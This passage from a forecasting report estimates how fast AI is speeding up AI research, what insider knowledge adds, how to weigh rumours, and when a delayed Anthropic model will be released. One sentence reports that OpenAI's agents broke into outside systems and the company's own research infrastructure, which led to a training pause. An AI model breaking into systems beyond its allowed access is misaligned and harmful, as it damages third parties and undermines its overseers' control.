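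Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* put the share at under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervise the work.

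None of these figures shows how much sooner a model is ready. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold increase in code almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. Kwa tried to convert it into research output. If M is the increase in code and β the share of time that researchers used to spend coding, a standard economic model gives

researcher speed-up = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the speed-up is 2.8. It hardly changes if other research tasks substitute for coding more easily, or less easily, than the model assumes. Kwa settled on about 2.5, because AI may write longer code than people do and researchers now produce tools they would not have bothered to write by hand.

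Research also needs chips for experiments, so overall progress speeds up less than the researchers do. Kwa used a formula from Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If researchers work 2.8 times as fast, progress is then 1.77 times as fast. To double the pace of progress, they would have to work about 3.5 times as fast.

The same method gives a wider range for the 45-fold increase in code. Researchers would be 6.7 times as productive under the standard model, but only 3.7 times if other work is harder to replace with code (an elasticity of 0.5 in Kwa's terms). Progress would be 2.0 to 2.8 times as fast. The allowance for long-winded or barely useful code should probably be larger by now.

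Anthropic was far more cautious in converting staff speed-ups into overall progress. In an informal survey, staff estimated that Mythos Preview sped up their work about fourfold on average. Anthropic estimated that this made overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace would take a speed-up about ten times larger, or roughly 40-fold. If a 40-fold speed-up only doubles the pace of progress, the exponent on labour is about 0.19, compared with Greenblatt's 0.55.

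| Speed-up of researchers | Pace of progress with exponent 0.19 | Pace with exponent 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 7.6 |

Depending on the exponent, a fourfold speed-up either helps modestly or doubles the pace. Anthropic did not publish the calculation behind its figure. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company still did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

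METR then examined Anthropic's internal evidence and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), called it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found in its wider assessment that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3), and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

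Public scores give nearly the same answer. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best ECI score rose 12.9 points a year. From then until Fable 5.2, it rose 24.3 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast. If the second period ends at Fable 5.1 instead, the ratio is 1.6. An outsider could therefore have detected the change, but only after about a year of releases.

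The cause of the acceleration is harder to see from outside. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that faster researchers give a company a strong reason to buy more chips for experiments. Counting that extra compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic has passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires that the pace has doubled and that AI is the plausible cause. The split matters for forecasts because growth that comes from more chips will slow if chip deliveries slow.

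### Which steps get shorter

Coding, debugging and routine experiments have become much quicker. Anthropic describes how Claude took about two hours to find out why an upgrade had crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, which would usually take two to three days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 days for every human working day by mid-August. Researchers were also running a record number of experiments each, though OpenAI had more chips by then. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

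When some steps speed up, the others limit how much the total time can fall, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose a new base model takes ten months: five of research and engineering, four of pretraining, and one of outside testing and release preparation. If AI makes the research and engineering four times as fast, the total falls to 1.25 + 5 = 6.25 months. Even if research and engineering took no time, the model would still take five months. Anthropic has already found that human code review delays the rest of its work.

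A training run needs a certain amount of computation. Faster programmers don't increase the number of chips available, but they can make the training code more efficient. On a small test of this skill, Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3 times to 52 times within a year, but Anthropic warns against treating that as a gain for real training runs.

Companies may also choose shorter training runs. Epoch AI assumed that methods improve threefold a year when it estimated a best length of 8.6 months. If methods improved ninefold a year, which is twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, the combined rate g would be ln 9 + ln 1.35 = 2.50, and the best length, 1/g years, would fall to 4.8 months.

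Safety work can lengthen the schedule. After OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems and its own research infrastructure in July, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. When it restricted work on the GPT-6 Astra class again in August, computing power for those experiments fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models, so work on one product slowed while total reinforcement learning hardly changed.

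Chip supply changes least, because AI that writes better training code does not pour concrete or connect a power line.

A company may also use the time it saves to improve the next model rather than release it sooner. Fable 5.1 came 84 days after Fable 5 and scored 3.5 points higher. Fable 5.2 came 69 days after that and scored another 8 points higher. The gap between releases shrank by less than a fifth, while the gain in score more than doubled.

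## How much inside knowledge would improve the estimate

Employees of an AI company can find out when a training run began, whether earlier runs failed and which finished models are waiting for release. Outsiders have to infer this from release dates, prices and test scores. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that an employee's access is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He wrote this after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026.

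### The crystal ball

Shlegeris imagines choosing between a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise learn over the next n months and a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with the private information its staff normally get. If he would value them equally, the private information is worth n months. He counts only information that would help him make AI go well, and ignores other benefits of the job, such as using the newest models for research.

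He ranks knowledge of safety work first. Employees know far more than outsiders about how companies train a model's character, which problems come up and how managers react to them. Early knowledge of models' abilities comes second. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before its release and, by his count, kept o1 secret for ten months, so its staff knew long before anyone else that much better models existed. He thinks such head starts have become rare because competition now makes companies release models soon after testing them.

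He ranks technical secrets last, although a few would have been valuable. For example, early knowledge of the Chinchilla scaling laws would have helped an outsider predict progress. These were DeepMind's 2022 findings on how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text, and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew of them before DeepMind published. But outsiders can learn much from open-weight models about how developers train AI, and he doubts that most of the remaining secrets matter for safety.

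Employees of one company also learn little about its rivals from their jobs. DeepSeek's V3 was better than most people at American AI companies had expected, and ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who built it. Companies keep some projects secret from their own staff too. Shlegeris still guesses that taking a technical job at a company would close more than half of the information gap between an outsider like him and the chief executive.

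The 2.5-month figure is a judgement, and he says he is not very sure of it. Company staff he asked gave a similar median, but he would like someone to do a proper survey. He is also an unusually well-connected outsider, who talks to company researchers all the time and sometimes hears what sound like leaks. By the same reasoning, someone who gets the same news six weeks later than he does would value the job at about four months. How much progress 2.5 months represents also depends on the pace. It is about three ECI points at the usual 14 points a year, but five at Anthropic's recent pace of 24.

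The comparison understates how much the job would help in measuring hidden durations. A crystal ball shows only what will become public, and companies never publish most start dates or failed runs. More than seven months after GPT-5.5 came out, OpenAI has not said when the model's pretraining began. An employee who knew when pretraining ended could replace the range of 30 to 143 days for the remaining work with a single number.

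For predicting the next release date, however, seeing 76 days into the future may be more useful than working at the lab. OpenAI's main releases in 2026 came 63 days apart on average, so looking 76 days ahead would usually reveal the next one. An employee sees only the plan and is as prone to the planning fallacy as anyone else.

### What a short look ahead would have changed

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are a good test of the 2.5-month figure. She came third of 421 people in a survey about AI progress in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. On 14 January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and at that rate the longest would reach just under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent pace was faster,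 with 15 hours as her 20th percentile and 40 as her 80th.

Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. She had expected horizons to grow from five hours to 24 over the year, which takes 2.26 doublings. Reaching 12 hours takes 1.26, so more than half of that growth had already happened. Within two months of making the forecast, she called it much too conservative in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

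She did not rely on the 12-hour estimate alone, because it was very imprecise. METR's collection had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. AI agents had also completed a few very precisely specified projects, such as writing a compiler, that would take people weeks or months.

If Cotra had had Shlegeris's crystal ball on 14 January, she would have seen everything up to the end of March, including Opus 4.6 and METR's results. An Anthropic employee probably had Opus 4.6 already, because Kwa dates its internal use to late 2025. Either advantage would have corrected her forecast, but she still could not have tried Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff first used on 24 February and the company announced on 7 April.

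### Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI

Anthropic made an unusually bold forecast in its March 2025 recommendations to the White House for an AI action plan. It expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at least equal to those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields.

That autumn, Greenblatt examined Anthropic's prediction for Redwood Research in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He took it to mean that AI would be able to do virtually all AI research without human help, as well as most office work that people can do remotely. He proposed counting the prediction as wrong if AI clearly could do none of this by the start of July 2027. He assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, and put his own at 6%.

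Greenblatt's main reason was METR's trend, which pointed to a 50% time horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026. To meet Anthropic's date, AI would have to be doing practically all research engineering by then. Some people expected AI to speed up its own development enough to make up the difference, but he thought a large speed-up would come only at a higher level of ability. Others expected horizons to start growing much faster than exponentially. That would have had to happen within about two doublings, and he saw little sign of it in the data. He also thought breakthroughs big enough to break the trend were too rare to count on.

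To allow an earlier test, he worked backwards from powerful AI arriving in March 2027. By June 2026, engineers at the leading company should be working almost three times as fast as they would without AI, and AI should usually succeed at tasks that take an employee two weeks. By September, engineers should be working five times as fast, and AI should usually succeed at tasks that take many months.

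As of December 2026, the deadline has not passed, but Anthropic's date looks too early. Its staff reported a fourfold speed-up in April, ahead of Greenblatt's schedule, but Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) judged in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* that employees probably overestimate this effect. Kokotajlo's own median estimate of the coding speed-up in August was twofold. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research that month.

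Anthropic's chief executive has also used later dates. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote in June that powerful AI was likely if scaling continued "for only a year or two longer", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he warned that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

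Greenblatt, the company's critic, underestimated the pace of progress. Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, which the trend had not predicted until the end of the year. He expected AI to make research engineers about twice as fast by early 2027, and if Kokotajlo's estimate is right, it had roughly done so by August 2026. The company still expected too much, and Greenblatt may yet be right about the deadline.

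Amodei made a shorter-term forecast that is easier to check. In March 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic's securities filing gives a share of over 90% for its own code in September 2026, 18 months after he spoke, and other companies may well have taken longer. The timing also depends on the measure used. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites Amodei as having already put the company's share at about 90%, months before Anthropic reported over 80% for merged code in May.

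### Insiders and outsiders on the same questions

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders expect in six months will take six to 18 months. If the same ratio applied to Anthropic's forecast, which looked about 22 months ahead, powerful AI would arrive between January 2027 and September 2030. Nobody has tested the rule over such a long period.

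Other studies compare experts with superforecasters, which is only a rough substitute for comparing insiders with outsiders, because many experts work at universities. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about global risks in 2022, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that had been settled. On four AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

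Across all the settled questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual members beat a simple program that extended the existing trend, and neither did the median of all their forecasts. The program had an advantage because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. Still, an expert's opinion isn't necessarily better than an outsider's good trend line.

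Experience with AI may help people learn from their forecasting mistakes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a contest Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which experts and superforecasters at first underestimated AI progress. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

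A newer panel asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. Early results from the Forecasting Research Institute found industry leaders far more optimistic than the panel, but the industry professionals on the panel made much the same forecasts as other experts. The access an ordinary employee has therefore doesn't seem to change expectations much. Leaders know more than their staff, but they also have more reason to sound confident.

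Former insiders have also made mistakes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AI would match people at nearly all intellectual work by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) rates three of his eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and the rest as undecided. The wrong prediction, that open models would fall far behind, concerned other developers, and a job at OpenAI would have taught him little about them. *How did Leo do?* (2026) names revenue as his clearest miss.

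The next table compares some of these forecasts with the survey of 421 people, who answered around the end of 2024. Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025.

| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2025 score on SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Survey median | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best 2025 score on FrontierMath (mathematics) | Survey median | 40% | 40.7% |
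| Best 2025 score on Cybench (cybersecurity) | Survey median | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Survey median | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised AI revenue by mid-2026 | Aschenbrenner | $100 billion | $60 billion at most by March 2026 |
| Pace of progress, with *AI 2027* as 100% | Kokotajlo and co-authors | 100% | 70–90% by August 2026 |

The outsiders expected about half the actual revenue, whereas Aschenbrenner expected too much. But revenue was growing so quickly that he may have been only a few months early. In July, Wiblin (2026) said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that OpenAI and Anthropic were together on track for more than $200 billion a year by December. Cotra also erred in both directions for 2025. She found in Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too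 pessimistic about revenue.

The survey also gives a rough idea of how much one piece of inside information can help. Some people answered before OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, and others afterwards. The median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual result before the demonstration and about 10% above it afterwards, so seeing an unreleased model cut the error by about two-thirds. The later forecasts may have been too high partly because OpenAI reported a score of about 25% for o3, whereas the highest that Epoch AI later measured was 18.7%.

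### Rumours, hints and mood

Most outsiders get their inside information as rumours. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* describes how a rumour spreads on X. An account called "leo", which has a good record with leaks, posts a claim. A larger account, "Chubby", passes it on to more than 130,000 followers, and then investors and writers add theories. A reader may by then have seen the same claim from five accounts.

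Counting five posts as separate reports is a serious mistake if four of them only repeat the first. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a release in the next month, and a leaker is four times as likely to announce one when it is coming as when it isn't. One post raises the chance to 80%. Five independent posts of the same quality would raise it to 99.9%, because the odds become 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. If the other four posts are repeats, the chance stays at 80%.

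Rumours are most useful when the leaker has seen something that a company can't easily hide. In one of Axios's examples, people noticed that Anthropic seemed to be testing a successor to Fable 5 on some accounts and correctly guessed that it would be called Fable 5.1. Others find the names of unreleased models by taking apart a company's software. But these traces appear when the model is nearly ready, so they help to estimate when it will be released but hardly help to estimate when work on it began.

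Claims about earlier stages are harder to use. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, suggested that Anthropic had already trained a "Mythos 2" and was using it to train a "Mythos 3". No outsider can check this, and the names may not match any product. Precise dates are also best treated as approximate. The anonymous account that expected GPT-6 in August 2026 was wrong by only a few days, so its prediction was still accurate enough for someone planning by the month.

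Hints from staff vary even more in reliability. After an OpenAI employee posted about the company's programming tool Codex, some readers used numerology to predict when GPT-6 Astra would arrive. Employees can post a vague hint without consequences, whether or not a release is near, so it is weak evidence. A statement in a securities filing deserves more trust because a company can face legal penalties for a false one.

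Companies have reasons to shape what outsiders believe. A startup founder interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) said that AI companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and manage investors' expectations. Word of an impressive next model helps with that, and may keep customers from switching to a rival. Anthropic included its forecast of powerful AI in advice urging a government to act. The forecast may still be sincere, and Greenblatt treats it as the real view of Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark, though not necessarily of most employees.

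Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives early knowledge of a new pretraining run as an example of information that would help competitors. Outsiders are therefore likely to hear more about how good the next model will be than about when its training began.

A biased figure from inside can still be useful if the bias stays constant. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast in one survey and four times as fast seven months later. The gain over working without AI rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. If staff overstated the gain threefold both times, the true gain rose from about 0.08 to 1, which is still twelvefold. Kokotajlo and his co-authors use the growth between the surveys for this reason, although they think it was faster than usual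 because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's trend.

The industry's general mood is less reliable than most rumours. Wiblin recalls that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and expected them to need another decade. Two months later, after trying newer ones, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Many others changed their minds at the same time, mostly after using Claude Opus 4.5, although the ECI had been rising at a fairly steady rate throughout.

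### Will public evidence stay informative?

Shlegeris expects insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term, as competition forces companies to release models sooner. The advantage could later grow sharply. If one company's AI speeds up its research enough to put it safely ahead, that company will be under less pressure to release its best models, and could keep them for its own research while selling weaker ones. Outsiders might also hear less gossip just when they most need information, because a two-month delay would then cover much more progress.

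He also sees a problem in companies increasingly selling finished tools, such as programming agents, instead of direct access to a model. An outsider who can't tell which model a tool uses can't compare that model's price per token with its predecessor's or test its knowledge of recent events.

Many researchers expect more secrecy. Field and colleagues spoke to 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, 10 expected companies to keep models that can do AI research internal, and four expected companies to release them. The other six gave mixed answers, such as that it would vary by company. The sample was small and far from random, since 182 people were invited and 25 took part.

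The most common reason for expecting secrecy was that releasing a model would help competitors, and the second was the shortage of chips. One participant thought $100,000 of computing might do research that would otherwise take $1 million in salaries, in which case selling that computing to customers would be wasteful. Another expected companies to keep their largest base model private and release only smaller models distilled from it. Those who expected releases pointed mainly to the need for revenue, and several participants thought governments might intervene.

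Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 fits both views. It never put Mythos Preview on general sale, but it published test results after six weeks of internal use and released Fable 5, a comparable model, two months later. In November it paused general releases of new frontier models. If Anthropic's models kept improving at 24 ECI points a year and it held a model for six months, its best internal model would be about 12 points ahead of its best public one. If it held the model for only six weeks, the lead would be about three points.

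Disclosure laws could make up for some of the lost information. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to send the state's emergency office a summary every three months of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential, so they don't help the public directly. Kwon and Casper also found that the law covers models that a company uses "extensively" inside but doesn't define that word. It does not say which changes to a model require an update between reports, and it gives officials no independent way to check what companies tell them. New York's RAISE Act has similar weaknesses, although it does require developers to register.

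Quarterly reports may also come too late to warn officials. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it. If reports are due every 91 days, the chance that one is due within a 42-day period is 42/91, or 46%. For a model kept internal for half a year, at least one report would be due before the announcement.

Charnock and colleagues propose more detailed disclosures. Developers would explain how their internal models relate to their public ones, report scores on a few benchmarks relevant to AI research, and give the share of internal computing that goes to unreleased models. They would update the scores after each major internal change, or every 90 days if that came sooner. Sensitive details would at first go only to regulators or trusted auditors, and some could become public after a short delay.

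If companies published dated benchmark scores for their internal models, even months late, outsiders could measure the release lag directly. The scores would not necessarily show when a training run began, which is the date outsiders most lack.

People with continuing access to a company could supply that date. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of its employees, including to its training processes. He said the first evaluators had begun work by late November. They could record when each run starts, stops or fails, but others can use those records only if Anthropic lets the evaluators publish them.

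## Turning the evidence into a dated forecast

All these clues can go into a forecast with dates and probabilities. As an example, this section estimates when the public will be able to use the model whose pretraining Anthropic postponed from November 2026 to January 2027. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the model's size or how long the run should take, so the forecast is this report's own illustration. Its inputs are judgements based on the cases already described, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and redo the arithmetic.

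### Step 1: name the event and the stages before it

The forecast concerns one model, not the next product called Claude. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, points out that the delay affects an unreleased, more powerful generation and leaves the current models on sale. Anthropic can also keep building new products on its existing base models. A "Fable 5.3" released in February would not settle the forecast, because a few weeks is too short to pretrain, post-train and test a new base model.

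The event is therefore the first day ordinary customers can use a product whose base model came from the training run scheduled for January. Access for selected partners does not count. If Anthropic never confirms which run a product came from, forecasters will have to infer it from the price, the knowledge cutoff and the system card. They should agree beforehand on how to do this, or they could disagree about whether the event has happened.

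Four stages come before the event: the wait until pretraining starts, pretraining, the work that turns the base model into a product (post-training, testing and preparation for customers), and any extra delay because of concerns about misuse. The example assumes that the stages happen one after another, so the total will be shorter if any overlap.

### Step 2: pick reference classes

Here are three sets of past cases that a forecaster might reasonably use.

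| Past cases | Time between events | Date suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's latest releases: Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | 84 and 69 days | 24 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's largest model in each numbered generation: Claude 3 Opus, Claude Opus 4, Claude Fable 5 | 13.6 months on average | Late July 2027 |
| OpenAI's last confirmed base model, from renewed work on pretraining to the release of GPT-5.5 | About 11 months | 1 December 2027, counting from 1 January |

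The dates are more than ten months apart, and no formula can determine which is right. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes, and each class can have a different average, so a forecaster who tries several classes and reports only one can get almost any answer.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought the term "outside view" made this kind of carelessness easier. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he listed things he had heard people call by that name, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting any claim that sounds like science fiction. People had described one well-known forecast of AI progress to him as both an outside view and an inside view. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. Studies support using reference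 classes in some circumstances, and he objected that people claimed the same support for methods the studies had not tested. He recommended naming the method instead of calling it an outside or inside view.

One reviewer replied that people misuse the word "truth" too, and that this is no reason to give it up. The reviewer suggested that forecasters ask themselves and each other what they mean by an outside view. Another reviewer still found the distinction useful, because forecasters use one group of methods to look for patterns and the other to look for mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the first reviewer's milder advice sensible but stood by his own. Some other commenters suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", since there is always more than one. Others predicted that people would start calling whatever they did "reference class forecasting".

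That last worry applies to the table above. Kokotajlo reserves "analogy" for comparisons with few cases or weak similarities, and by that standard all three rows are analogies. Calling them reference classes doesn't make two or three cases more informative. The top row is also a trend extrapolation.

The debate suggests that a forecaster should choose the classes before working out the dates, report all of them, and prefer a class that measures the same thing as the forecast. The top row fails the last test because it measures how often Anthropic releases something. The second row is better, although Anthropic chooses the version numbers. The OpenAI case measures roughly the right thing, but it is a single case from another company and includes time spent on repairs.

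Dividing the project into stages makes more cases usable. GPT-4, for example, has a known date for the end of pretraining but no public start date, so its full lead time is unknown, but it can still help estimate the later stages.

### Step 3: give each stage a range

Each stage gets five values, which stand for its 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles. Each value has a 20% chance.

| Stage | Possible lengths (months) | Main basis |
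|---|---|---|
| Wait after 1 January 2027 until pretraining starts | 0, 0, 1, 1, 3 | Anthropic's stated month, which it may extend |
| Pretraining | 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 | Usual run lengths, with a limit of about nine months |
| Post-training, testing and preparation | 2, 3, 3, 4, 7 | GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.5 |
| Extra hold over misuse | 0, 0, 0, 2, 6 | Two months before Fable 5, almost nine for GPT-2 |

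The wait is never negative because Anthropic gave six weeks as the minimum delay. The eight months for pretraining could be one long run, or a four-month run that fails and has to be restarted. The extra hold is usually zero because Anthropic has most of 2027 to improve the misuse classifiers it is waiting for.

The model may also never reach the public. Anthropic shelved Claude 3.5 Opus and never put Mythos Preview on general sale. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The example includes a 10% chance that the model never goes on general sale, applied after the stages are added up.

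### Step 4: add the stages

The forecast should be later than 1 September 2027, the date given by adding the middle values (1 + 4 + 3 + 0 = 8 months). Each stage can run over by more than it can finish early, so delays in some stages usually outweigh time saved in others. Ordinary plans that add the most typical length of every stage are too optimistic for the same reason.

A simulation avoids this by picking one value at random for each stage, adding the four values and repeating the process thousands of times. With five values per stage, there are only 5⁴ = 625 combinations, so we can calculate them all and get the exact result that a long simulation would approach. If the stages are independent, only 198 of the 625 totals, or 32%, are eight months or less. Half are ten months or less, and the average is 10.8 months.

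The durations of the stages are probably not independent, because a larger model takes longer to pretrain, post-train and test. According to Rojas, the staff whom Anthropic is moving to safety work come from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams (inference means running a finished model), so the loss could slow several stages at once. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) make a similar allowance in *Timelines Forecast*, the supplement to *AI 2027* that estimates when AI will surpass human programmers. They add up several gaps between today's AI and that point, and they sample the gaps with a positive correlation because the difficulties are likely to be related.

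Correlation leaves the average total unchanged but makes extreme totals more common. For stages with standard deviations σᵢ and correlations ρᵢⱼ,

variance of the total = Σσᵢ² + 2Σρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

where the second sum covers each pair of stages once. With independent stages the second sum is zero. The variances of the four stages are 1.20, 4.24, 2.96 and 5.44, which add up to 13.84, so the standard deviation of the total is √13.84 = 3.7 months.

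The stages are completely linked if a single draw sets the value of every stage. A trial that uses the shortest value for one stage then uses the shortest for all of them, and the five possible totals are 4, 6, 8, 12 and 24 months. Using a single draw in 40% of trials and separate draws in the rest links the stages partially, with correlations of nearly 0.4 between them.

| How the stages vary | Middle 80% of totals | Release dates | Standard deviation |
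|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 6–16 months | July 2027 to May 2028 | 3.7 months |
| Partly linked | 5–18 months | June 2027 to July 2028 | 5.3 months |
| Completely linked | 4–24 months | May 2027 to January 2029 | 7.1 months |

The interval doubles from 10 months to 20 even though no stage's range has widened. Stages can also be negatively correlated. If a late start pushed Anthropic to shorten its testing, the shorter testing would partly offset the delay and the interval would narrow. Complete linkage is unrealistic, so the example continues with the partly linked version.

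Multiplying its probabilities by 0.9, to allow for the chance that the model never comes out, gives the forecast.

| Public release by | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | 21% |
| 1 October 2027 | 44% |
| 1 January 2028 | 66% |
| 1 July 2028 | 81% |
| Never | 10% |

The probability passes 50% in November 2027. Other reasonable inputs could easily move that date by two or three months, so the percentages are less exact than they look. Using only five values per stage also leaves out very long delays, such as those from a second failed run.

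### Step 5: compare it with past release gaps

The last two gaps between Anthropic's releases averaged 76.5 days, and a gap of that length after Fable 5.2 would end on about 24 January 2027. Under the forecast above, Anthropic can't release this model by then, because even the shortest combination of stages lasts until 1 May. If Anthropic kept releasing a model every 76.5 days, it would release four others before November 2027, so the two calculations could both be right, but about different models.

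The gap between numbered generations is a fairer comparison and gives a date of late July 2027, or early September if the unusual six-week delay is added. Those dates are two to four months earlier than the middle of the staged forecast but well inside its interval. Much of the difference comes from the extra hold, which adds 1.6 months on average. Someone who expected Anthropic to finish its classifiers by summer would move the forecast towards the earlier dates.

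If the two methods had disagreed by a year, the reason would have been worth finding. The stages might have overlapped more than the calculation allows, or past generations might have reused older base models.

### Step 6: update on silence

A forecast should change even when nothing happens. Let T be the time of release, F(t) the probability that it comes by time t, and s the time that has already passed. If the model is still not out at s, the probability that it comes by a later time t is

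P(T ≤ t | T > s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

The rule removes every simulated case in which the release would already have happened and recalculates the shares among the rest. For example, suppose 1 July 2027 passes without a release. In the original forecast, F(s) = 0.208 for that date and F(t) = 0.438 for 1 October. The updated probability of a release in those three months is (0.438 − 0.208)/(1 − 0.208) = 0.29, up from 0.23 originally.

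| No release by | Chance of release in the next three months | Chance that it never comes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | 21% | 10% |
| 1 July 2027 | 29% | 13% |
| 1 October 2027 | 40% | 18% |
| 1 January 2028 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 April 2028 | 20% | 43% |
| 1 July 2028 | 6% | 54% |

Until October, silence makes a release in the near future more likely, because the project has had more time to finish. From January 2028 the same silence makes it less likely. By then most of the cases in which everything went normally have dropped out, leaving mainly those with a failed run, a long hold or a cancelled product. (The fall to 6% is exaggerated, since the five-value ranges leave out very long delays.)

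Whether a quiet month suggests that a release is near or that the project is in trouble depends on the tail of the distribution, which covers unusually long waits. Each of these invented examples has a 50% chance of release by month 10. The percentages are the chance of release in the following month.

| Distribution | After 6 months | After 10 months | After 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread between months 5 and 15 | 11% | 20% | 100% |
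| Same chance every month | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Heavy tail: P(T > t) = 5/t from month 5 | 14% | 9% | 7% |

The even spread has a deadline, so the expected remaining wait shrinks with each month that passes without a release. If the chance of release is the same every month, the expected remaining wait doesn't change. With the heavy tail, the remaining wait probably grows as time passes. After 10 months the median remaining wait is another 10 months, and after 20 months it is another 20. Engineering with a fixed amount of work left is closest to the even spread, while a project that may be stuck on an unsolved problem has a heavier tail.

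Unfinished gaps also affect averages. Fable 5.2 had been out for 26 days by 5 December 2026. Leaving this gap out ignores information, but counting it as a finished gap of 26 days would make releases look too frequent. If the chance of a release is the same every day, the best estimate of the average gap is the total time divided by the number of finished gaps, or (84 + 69 + 26)/2 = 89.5 days.

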